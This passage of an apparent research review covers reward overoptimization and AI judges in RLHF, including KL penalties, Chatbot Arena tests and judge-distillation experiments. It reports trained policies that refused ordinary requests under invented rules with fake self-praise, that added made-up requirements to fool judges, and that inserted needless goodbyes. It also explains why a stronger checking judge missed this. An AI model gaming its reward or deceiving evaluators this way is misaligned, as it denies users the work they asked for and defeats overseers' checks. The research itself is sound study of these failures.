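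$$\chi^2 = \frac{g^2}{1-r^2},$$

which is about 5.3 in this example.

For best-of-N the divergence is $(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$, so we can calculate the N at which the guarantee ends. If the judge's scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.9, it ends at about N = 57. This is more encouraging than the win-rate bound. If the true rewards are also normal, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 86% agreement, and at that level the win-rate bound gave no guarantee.

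But a developer cannot infer the correlation from the agreement rate. For the judge with the 1% exploit, the correlation between its percentiles and true quality is 0.94. The exploit is already the worst response, so lowering its quality to −10, on a scale where ordinary responses run from 0 to 1, changes no comparisons and leaves agreement at 98%. Yet the correlation drops to about 0.09, which is so low that the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

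Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that developers should penalize chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. Chi-squared grows with the factor by which a response has become more likely, while KL grows only with the logarithm of that factor, which is about 6.9 for a response that is 1,000 times as likely as before. In their language-model experiment, the two penalties did about equally well, and both did far better than no penalty.

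### Light and heavy tails

The KL penalty is nevertheless the usual safeguard, and Kwa and colleagues examine when it can work. They write the judge's score as true quality plus an error and consider how often the error is extreme. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while power laws, which describe many financial losses, are heavy-tailed.

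Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the base policy except that it raises the share of its outputs scoring above a threshold $t$ to $1/t$. This increases its average score by about one point or more, whatever the threshold. Its KL divergence from the base policy depends on how rare such scores were to begin with. The table compares a power law, in which the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, with an exponential distribution, in which it is $e^{-t}$.

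| Threshold | Share of outputs above it | KL cost, power law | KL cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 0.99 nats |

With the power law, the required KL divergence falls toward zero as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, some policy has an average score as high as desired and a KL divergence as small as desired. If the extreme scores come from the judge's errors, such a policy nearly always gives ordinary responses and occasionally gives one that the judge greatly overrates. Its true quality is no better than the base policy's, and a KL penalty barely discourages it.

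When the error has light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small increase in its average. For the exponential distribution in the table, no policy can raise the average by a full point with a KL divergence below 0.31 nats. A KL penalty therefore limits how much of the reward can come from error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without bound as the developer relaxes the penalty.

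To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although one plot of the larger model's scores on random text was ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found was so unlikely under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, about the same as best-of-N with N = 1.7 million. That would raise the average score by only about 0.02. They searched a tiny part of the possible sequences, so there may be worse ones.

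An AI judge that grades from 1 to 10, or whose reward is a win rate, cannot have heavy-tailed scores because its scores have a maximum. This removes the danger from heavy tails, but the exploit in the worked example is still possible because it needs only a score slightly above the rest.

The independence assumption is the weak point, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. They suggest that responses the reward model greatly overrates also tend to have features that people dislike. This would explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, even if reward models' errors are light-tailed. Neither the shape of the score distribution nor an agreement rate would reveal this dependence.

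### How much improvement the data can support

In 2022, Gao and colleagues described the rise and fall of true quality with two formulas. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold evaluator's score changes as

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For best-of-N, quality peaks when the KL divergence is $(\alpha/2\beta)^2$. This formula was chosen using batches of up to 1,000 responses and still fit well when tested on batches of up to 60,000.

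These formulas describe data and are not theorems, and estimating their coefficients requires a gold evaluator. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clear rule for the amount of preference data. They found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and the amount of training data. If so, offline accuracy is informative when the reward models are of a similar kind and are trained on data from the same source.

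Four years later, Aouad and colleagues supplied a rule for the data. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer has $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Whatever the method, the gain over the base policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

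where $K$ is the KL budget. They also construct a case that reaches this limit up to a constant factor.

In the minimum, the limit from $K$ arises because a policy that stays close to the base policy cannot concentrate on the best responses, even if those responses are known. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the developer knows nothing about the rest, and the best of $n$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average.

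More data therefore raises the data limit very slowly. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. The formula also suggests a KL budget of roughly $\log(pM)$. A developer who sets a smaller budget gives up improvement that the data could support, while a larger budget risks overoptimization with no gain.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator and trained much smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with each smaller model. The square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these scores. But with the smallest models, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, compared with 99.2% for the square root, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.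 When they added noise that changed a third of the labels, the square root explained about 95% to 96%.

The rule has not yet been tested with human raters or on policies whose weights were changed by training. The best N in each case was chosen using the gold evaluator, so the results show how much improvement was available, but not how a developer without a gold evaluator would find it. The rule is also hard to apply to a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, because such a model learned mostly from ordinary text and has no obvious $M$.

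### What the guarantees require

Offline agreement supports a limited amount of optimization, and the limit depends on quantities that an agreement rate does not measure, though a developer can estimate some of them. The developer can estimate how far training has moved the policy by comparing the probabilities that the trained and base policies assign to each response. If people give numerical ratings to the base policy's responses, the developer can also estimate how well the judge's scores correlate with those ratings, but this estimate could be far too high if the sample misses even one rare, disastrous response.

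Coverage is harder to measure because it depends on how often the base policy produces responses that only a better policy would favor. A fixed sample also cannot show how the judge's errors relate to quality on kinds of responses it does not contain.

A judge can still work well without a guarantee. At 75% agreement, the win-rate bound guarantees nothing from N = 4 onward, yet the judge with independent normal noise still picked excellent responses at N = 256. The theorems cover every judge with a given error, including the worst, so they don't show how a developer's particular judge will behave. Finding that out takes an experiment in which someone optimizes a policy against the judge and then checks the results by other means.

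## Trained policies rated by people: summaries and Chatbot Arena votes

Few teams have trained policies against a reward and had people rate the results in a way that can be compared with the reward's offline accuracy. OpenAI did so with summaries in 2020, and a group at Berkeley did so with chatbot answers in 2024. Both trained their policies against reward models rather than AI judges that read instructions.

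### Learning to summarize from labelers' choices

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Paid labelers read a post with two summaries and chose the better one, and the team collected about 65,000 of these choices. The reward model started as a language model that could already write summaries, with an extra layer that outputs a single number $r$. For each post $x$, training reduced the loss

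$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $y^+$ is the summary that the labeler chose and $y^-$ the other one. A summary that scores one point higher than another therefore has a predicted 73% chance of winning. The team then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score, with a KL penalty to keep it near the supervised model it started from.

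Labelers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43%.

The reward model also did well offline. On summaries of news articles, which it had never trained on, the 6.7-billion-parameter version agreed with a labeler 66.5% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, a difference well within the standard error of 4.3 points. By the usual test of agreement with human raters, this reward model could have replaced a labeler.

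### Stronger optimization

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize policies against a reward model. They used an earlier model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about three-quarters as many comparisons as the later one. They varied the KL penalty to produce policies optimized to different degrees, and labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under stronger optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

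The appendix lists three policies trained against this reward model, with KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, and includes summaries from a far more extreme policy, at 250 nats. That policy's summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of other posts used much the same phrases, including the misspellings, though they still gave the rough gist.

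The begging probably arose because about two-thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, and the posters often wanted advice. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the question doesn't belong. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original summary only 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the larger model. But the larger model preferred a post's title to the same title repeated twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller one.

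Offline accuracy would probably not have revealed the anti-correlation. The final reward model of the same size agreed with labelers on 67.5% of pairs of summaries from a supervised model, and labelers agreed with each other on 70.8%. Doubling the training data raised accuracy by only about 1.1 points, so the earlier version was probably only slightly less accurate.

But the main results used far less optimization than 250 nats. The final policies were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, and people still preferred their summaries to the human-written ones. The final reward models were also trained on about 8,700 comparisons between summaries by policies trained against the earlier reward model. Part of the final reward models' success may therefore come from labels on the kind of summary that training produces.

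### Agreement on the trained policy's own summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how agreement changed after the policy was trained. They drew both summaries in each pair from the same model, so quality differences between models could not make the choice easier. The table shows how often each method picked the same summary as a labeler. ROUGE is an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one.

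| Compared with a labeler | Supervised model's summaries | Trained policy's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

ROUGE's agreement with human raters fell from slightly above chance to chance, although its formula had not changed. Agreement for the larger reward model, which had supplied the reward for this policy, fell by about seven points but stayed well above chance.

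Agreement between labelers also fell by about ten points, which suggests that the trained policy's summaries were harder for anyone to tell apart. The reward model still agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other, so its lower agreement doesn't show that it had become a worse judge. A team that checks a judge's agreement with people on a trained policy's outputs therefore needs to measure agreement between people on those outputs too, or it may attribute a drop to the judge when the comparisons have become harder.

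This kind of check can also miss a serious problem that all of the policy's summaries share. If every summary begs for help, the begging can't affect which one wins. Comparing the policy's summaries with human-written ones, as the labelers did in the optimization test, would expose the problem.

The reward models also had a measurable bias toward length. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other people and the reward models then compared the versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model preferred it 89.2% of the time, about the same as people (88.6%). When the edit made it shorter, the reward model preferred it only 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for people. (The main text gives 62.6% and 76.4%, a slightly larger gap.)

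The trained policies wrote longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the larger policy's advantage over supervised learning, but people also tended to prefer longer summaries, so the extra length wasn't all error. Adjusting for length lowered the policy's win rate against the human-written summaries by about five points, to roughly 65%. The 48-token limit probably helped by leaving the policy little room for padding.

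The study also gives some support to offline testing, because ROUGE had the lowest agreement with labelers and was also the worst metric to optimize. In best-of-N selection from batches of up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether offline scores predict what people think of a trained policy in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, compares a reward model's scores with 16,038 human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, and with answer keys for mathematics, code and other tasks. To find out which of these measurements best predict people's opinions of a trained policy, they trained one policy with each of nine popular reward models.

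Everything except the reward model stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the responses, and for each prompt the highest-scoring one became the preferred response in a training pair. A response from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. The team then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs.

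They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes on these policies and a few unmodified models. A statistical model turned the votes into a rating for each policy and unmodified model.

The untrained Llama model scored 1178. The best policy scored 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of decided votes against the untrained model. Four policies were clearly better than the untrained model, and a fifth was slightly better. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, so voters detected no improvement from training them against a popular reward model.

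### Which measurements predicted the votes

The published scores make it possible to calculate how well each offline measurement tracks the policies' ratings.

| Measurement on the human votes | Correlation with the trained policy's rating |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on individual pairs | 0.71 |
| Share of chatbots it can confidently tell apart | 0.40 |
| Match with the chatbots' win rates against each other | 0.33 |
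| Match with people's confident orderings of chatbots | 0.12 |
| Match with people's ranking of chatbots (Kendall) | 0.06 |
| Match with people's ranking of chatbots (Spearman) | −0.05 |

Accuracy on individual pairs (the agreement rate with ties left out) was the best predictor in this group. On the tasks with answer keys, average accuracy correlated with the ratings at about 0.60, and accuracy on mathematics alone at about 0.75. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and the votes.

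This is evidence in favor of offline agreement, but it comes from only nine reward models. With so few, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The relationship is also loose in individual cases. One reward model agreed with people on 62.4% of pairs, yet its policy did no better than untrained Llama, while another agreed on only 59.1% and its policy gained 22 points.

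The failure of the ranking measures is more surprising, because a judge that ranks chatbots as people do seems trustworthy. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 sampled chatbots most like people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. But it chose the right answer in only 56.6% of individual pairs, the lowest of the nine, and the policy trained with it scored slightly below untrained Llama. A ranking averages over many answers from each chatbot, so mistakes on individual answers can cancel out, but a policy has to learn from those individual answers. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the same work, Frick, Li and colleagues therefore suggest using accuracy to choose a training reward and rank correlation to choose an evaluator.

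An older benchmark, RewardBench, did even worse, because higher scores among these nine reward models went with lower ratings for the trained policies. The team had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so their scores may have varied too little to predict anything.

### Why the weakest category matters

Frick and colleagues also split the human votes into six overlapping categories, such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts. For nearly every measurement, a reward model's performance in its weaker categories predicted the ratings better than its average did. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 when they used a score near the bottom of each reward model's range.

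Their explanation is that a policy can exploit any category of prompt in which its reward model is weak. Imagine two reward models that both average 65% accuracy over six equally common categories. The first scores 65% in every category, while the second scores 70% in five and 40% in the sixth. In the sixth, the second model usually scores the worse answer higher, so training makes the policy worse there, and more training is unlikely to help.

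As an extreme case, the benchmark includes a baseline that favors the longer answer. It agreed with people 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine reward models used for training. But when people preferred the shorter answer, it agreed with them only 6.1% of the time. A policy trained on this baseline would learn to write long answers even when people preferred shorter ones.

AI judges can also be weak in particular categories. With one set of instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people on 67.3% of all pairs, more than any of the nine reward models, and on 68.1% of coding prompts. But it was right only 54% of the time when choosing between a correct and an incorrect program by the same model. Frick and colleagues did not train policies against AI judges, so the votes don't show how much this weakness would matter in training.

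### Why this was a gentle test

The experiment put little optimization pressure on the reward models, since picking the best of 16 responses corresponds to only 1.8 nats of KL divergence. The responses also all came from the original Llama model, so the reward models never scored anything the policy had learned to write during training.

Frick and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning on fresh responses may place different demands on a reward model. To check for overoptimization directly, they measured the quality of the answers a reward model picks from groups of up to 32. Averaged over the tasks with answer keys, this quality correlated with the ratings at about 0.59, close to the correlation for average accuracy on the same tasks. Frick and colleagues suggest that such measurements may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimization. Voters saw only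 one version of each policy, so the experiment could not reveal a rise followed by a fall like the one in the summarization study. The results are best read as evidence that offline accuracy helps a developer choose a reward for a short, mild round of training.

### Ratings from people since 2025

Few studies so far have had people rate policies trained against AI judges, and recent ones tend to be small or to use reward models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small blind comparison between a policy trained by reinforcement learning and its base policy. A majority of the human raters favored the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the base policy in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. A majority of four AI judges favored the trained policy in 63.3% and the base policy in 13.3%. Excluding ties, the trained policy won about 85% of cases with the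 human raters and 83% with the AI judges. This is a good result for automatic evaluation, although the raters were not experts and the test covers only one training run.

Larger tests come from Meta's chatbots and use people's behavior instead of formal ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a message a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them optimized for hearts, the reward model's average offline score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use.

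The team then trained two policies partly on this score and tested each on at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the score and by 28% with a larger one. But the second policy also began to insert goodbyes for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and its score from a separate helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation.

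The reward model had correctly predicted that hearts would increase. But people also give hearts for reasons unrelated to how useful an answer is, and training had given them more of those reasons. A correlation of 0.95 with live behavior could not reveal this, because training had not rewarded the ten earlier chatbots for ending conversations early.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer effort to make Meta's role-playing characters more engaging. The team repeatedly trained new versions against reward models, released them and collected fresh data from users. Before the public launch, people consistently preferred new versions to earlier ones in side-by-side comparisons. After the launch, seven of eight released versions increased engagement in week-long trials. The team also tried to keep the policy from exploiting the reward models. It used a reward model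 that scores each response separately for reinforcement learning, and checked new versions with a second one that compares two responses. It also filtered the preference data by differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward models would not learn to favor those features. The fresh data probably helped as well, because the reward models kept learning from responses that recent policies had written.

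## Judges trained to copy a stronger judge

Researchers can evaluate a policy throughout training if they use a gold evaluator instead of human raters. Liu, Yu and colleagues did this for AI judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated one large model's verdicts as correct, trained smaller judges to reproduce them, and then trained policies with the smaller judges providing the reward.

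Some of the smaller judges agreed with the large model about equally well, yet the large model rated the policies trained with them very differently. When Liu and colleagues read the highly rated responses, they found that the policies that wrote them had learned to deceive the large model too.

### How the experiment worked

The gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It read a prompt and a response and scored the response with a whole number from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues collected its scores on examples from Tulu 3, a public set of preference data, and used them to train judges from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The judges had between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

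Non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately and learned only from the gold evaluator's scores. Reasoning judges wrote out their thinking before giving a score. They first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning, a technique called distillation, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for matching its verdicts. A reasoning judge takes more compute to train and run, so the largest one had only 8 billion parameters.

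In the main runs, each judge supplied the reward for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues trained them with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using eight responses to each prompt and no KL penalty. A full run took about 120 hours, and the judge scored at least 1.2 million responses. At intervals, the training judge and the gold evaluator both scored the policy's responses to a set of test prompts.

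Policies in preliminary runs had learned to manipulate the judges, so Liu and colleagues also tried to make the judges hard to fool. They marked the start and end of each response in the judges' instructions and told the judges to treat any response crafted to win a high score as very poor.

### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

On a scale from 0 to 9, giving an 8 instead of a 9 is a smaller mistake than giving a 1, but a simple count of matches treats the two alike. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can take the size of each disagreement into account:

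$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were paired at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues multiply it by 100. If disagreement is measured as the squared difference between two scores, an alpha of 87.8 means that the average squared difference is 12.2% of what random pairing would give. It does not mean that the two judges gave the same score 87.8% of the time, so these figures are not comparable with GPT-4's 85% on MT-Bench. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 80 on this scale, and almost every judge in the table meets that standard.

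| Judge | Agreement with the gold evaluator (alpha × 100) | Trained policies, according to the gold evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Quality kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Quality kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, without distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
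| 8B, reasoning at medium length | 86.0 | Better than with brief reasoning, but worse than with full reasoning |
| 8B, brief reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking than at medium length |

A developer selecting for the highest agreement would have picked the 14B judge with rubrics, but the policies trained with it ended up reward hacking. The 4B reasoning judge's agreement with the gold evaluator was almost four points lower, yet its policies kept improving according to the gold evaluator. Three judges had agreement scores between 85.9 and 86.0, and training with each led to a different outcome.

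Nearly all the policies eventually received close to the maximum reward of 9 from the judge that trained them, whether the gold evaluator's scores were rising or falling, so the training judges' scores did not reveal the declines.

Agreement still helped predict how good the resulting policies would be when the judges differed only in how long they reasoned. Liu and colleagues compared versions of the 8B judge that reasoned for an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Agreement rose with length, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and the policies improved in the same order. Agreement was much less predictive when the judges had been trained in different ways.

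Without distillation, the 4B reasoning judge's agreement fell by less than a point, but the policies trained with it hacked the reward instead of steadily improving. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold evaluator's reasoning during training. One plausible explanation is that a judge can match the gold evaluator on familiar responses by relying on different cues, then disagree with it on the unfamiliar responses that training produces. A judge that has also learned how the gold evaluator reasons may still agree with it on those responses.

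Rubrics were a less direct way to pass on the gold evaluator's standards. The gold evaluator wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the 14B non-reasoning judge used it both in its own training and when scoring the policy. The criteria raised the judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before training but added only about two points after training, and they did not prevent reward hacking.

These results do not show that reasoning judges are always better. In story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues usually trained better policies with judges that answered without reasoning.

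### Larger judges, KL penalties and pairwise judges

Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking and let the policy reach a higher peak first, but every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking by the end. With a larger judge, the developer therefore has more time to stop training while the policy is still improving. Among the smallest judges, with 1.7 billion parameters, reasoning raised the policy's peak and made its later decline less severe.

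Liu and colleagues then added a KL penalty to runs with the 14B non-reasoning judge and the Llama policy. They tried weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the policy hacked the reward in a similar way every time. Gao and colleagues had also found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score. Laidlaw and colleagues, however, got much better results with a penalty than without one.

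The largest of these weights may have been too small. If a response's reward is one unit above the rest after GRPO's rescaling, then under the exponential formula in the worked example, a weight of 0.1 would let that response become about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely relative to the others. This is a rough estimate because the rescaling changes during training. A much larger weight might have prevented the reward hacking, but it could also have prevented the policy from improving.

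Pairwise judges followed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues trained two 8B judges to pick the response that the gold evaluator preferred. Training raised the non-reasoning judge's agreement with the gold evaluator on test pairs from 79.8% to 90.0%, and the reasoning judge's from 85.0% to 94.8%. These are ordinary agreement rates, and both trained judges scored higher than GPT-4 did with people on MT-Bench. The same percentage is less impressive here, because a single model's verdicts are probably easier to predict than those of many people who disagree with one another.

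Liu and colleagues then used each pairwise judge to train a Llama-3.1-8B policy. The gold evaluator compared each policy's responses with those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The policy trained with the reasoning judge did well in these comparisons, while the one trained with the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking. So 90% agreement with the gold evaluator itself on a fixed sample was not enough to make the judge a safe reward. Pairwise training took about six times as long as training with individual scores, and Liu and colleagues did not run larger versions of this test.

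### What the highly rated policies had learned

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold evaluator's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues took this to mean that the policies had discovered an effective strategy, and identified it by reading the responses.

The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests. It justified each refusal with a made-up rule and added a fake assessment that praised the refusal. When a user asked for an essay on the habits that lead to success, the policy refused. The gold evaluator treated the rule as real, judged the refusal correct, and gave the response 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 responses by hand and found that the policy used this strategy consistently.

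They then tried to make the gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, recognize the trick. Its instructions already warned against manipulation, and OpenAI had trained the model with such attacks in mind. Liu and colleagues changed the format, content and structure of the instructions and added rules aimed at this pattern, but after several attempts the model still failed to detect it.

In the earlier comparison, the 4B reasoning judge produced better policies than the 14B judge only according to the gold evaluator. A person who wanted an essay would presumably find a refusal useless, however high the gold evaluator scored it.

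Distillation may also have succeeded for a less encouraging reason. A judge that learns to reason like the gold evaluator may acquire the same weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the judge can also fool the gold evaluator. The non-reasoning judges probably had weaknesses that the gold evaluator did not share, which would explain why it could detect reward hacking in the policies trained with them. On this reading, distillation made the judges more similar to an evaluator that was itself easy to deceive.

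### The same strategy on a public benchmark

The gold evaluator had supplied the training data for every judge, so perhaps only judges trained on its data were vulnerable. Liu and colleagues tested this with Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They used GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, as the judge. It had played no part in the training, and it compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Arena-Hard also used a different kind of prompt.

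The table gives the share of comparisons each model won, adjusted for style. The baseline was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and OpenAI's o3-mini for the hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, 8B pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
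| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

Two policies built on a small model from 2024 came close to o3, one of the strongest models in the comparison. On creative writing, both did better than Gemini 2.5 and won more than twice as often as a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. Without the adjustment for style, the policy trained with the pairwise judge won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of those on hard prompts, more than any other model.

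That policy used a somewhat different strategy, adding requirements to the user's request and then meeting them, so that the baseline model's answer seemed to have ignored the instructions. In one example, a user asked for a short program to take screenshots from a video. The policy wrote a program but surrounded it with invented rules about the answer's format. GPT-4.1 treated those rules as the user's own and marked the baseline model down for breaking them.

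For the hard prompts, Arena-Hard requires the judge to write its own answer before it looks for mistakes in the two it is comparing. This safeguard may be one reason the policy trained with the 4B judge won only 39.1% of comparisons on those prompts. But in the screenshot example, GPT-4.1's own answer also followed the invented rules, so the safeguard gave it a false standard to judge by.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* that the benchmark's first version had passed a strict test of agreement with people, with a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings. They validated it on leading chatbots from Chatbot Arena, whose answers probably looked nothing like those of a policy that had learned to deceive judges. Frick and colleagues had suggested using this kind of ranking measure to choose an evaluator. A strong result on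 ordinary chatbots evidently does not protect an evaluator from a policy trained against a different judge.

The strategy transferred less well from policies built on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the base models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may also share weaknesses because they come from the same company. The result shows that deception can transfer to a judge not used in training, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

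### Why a stronger judge is not enough of a check

A common precaution is to train a policy with a weaker judge and check it with a stronger one. This check exposed reward hacking by policies trained with non-reasoning judges. But the stronger judge shared the distilled judges' error and gave high scores to the policies trained with them, which also scored well on the public benchmark. A developer who saw only the scores would have had two apparently independent reasons to think the training had succeeded.

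A second judge is useful only if it rejects some of the bad responses that the first one accepts. A judge that is more accurate on ordinary responses may not do this. If both judges believe invented rules are real, a policy that learns to invent rules will score well with both. In this case, people discovered the problem by reading the responses, and they didn't need a large sample because the policy refused ordinary requests so consistently.

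Later research still relies on the same gold evaluator. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained policies on questions in medicine and science, with either a small Qwen model or gpt-oss-20b as the training judge. It used gpt-oss-120b only to grade the trained policies. The grader had specific criteria for each question, which may make it harder for empty refusals to score well. There is no particular reason to think that these policies deceived the grader, but high scores would not rule this out.

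### Agreement with a model and approval by people

Liu and colleagues measured their judges' agreement only with gpt-oss-120b, and no panel of people rated the trained policies. The experiment shows directly that a judge can match a known target on a fixed sample and then diverge from it during training. Its evidence about human approval is indirect, since it rests on the researchers' own reading of the responses and on the reasonable assumption that people dislike needless refusals.

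Votes from Chatbot Arena give that assumption some support. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared users' votes on 49,938 pairs of answers with the verdicts of two AI judges. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons when users voted, 31% when GPT-4o judged them and 27% when Llama 3 70B did.

Users declared ties more often, which explains part of the difference. With ties left out, the ethical refusals won about 14% of the time with users, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama. The gap was much smaller for refusals that cited a technical limit, such as a lack of current data: 26% with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. So these AI judges were especially lenient toward refusals that gave an ethical reason.

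Many of the users' requests may have been ones that a chatbot should refuse, and Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the judges were right. The policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused harmless requests, which is much harder to defend. The votes show that AI judges were lenient toward refusals even when no policy had been trained against them, but the two studies used different judge models, so the votes do not prove that a general leniency caused the policies' behavior.

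Fewer than 3% of the answers were ethical refusals, so a judge could get every pair containing one wrong and still agree with users on nearly 95% of all pairs.

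## Story-writing judges: the better evaluator as the worse reward

In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the judges that trained the highest-rated policies reasoned before giving a score. With judges of short stories, Raychev and colleagues found that those that answered immediately usually trained policies that the gold evaluator rated higher, even though judges that reasoned first agreed with that evaluator more often at every size tested.

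### How the judges and policies learned

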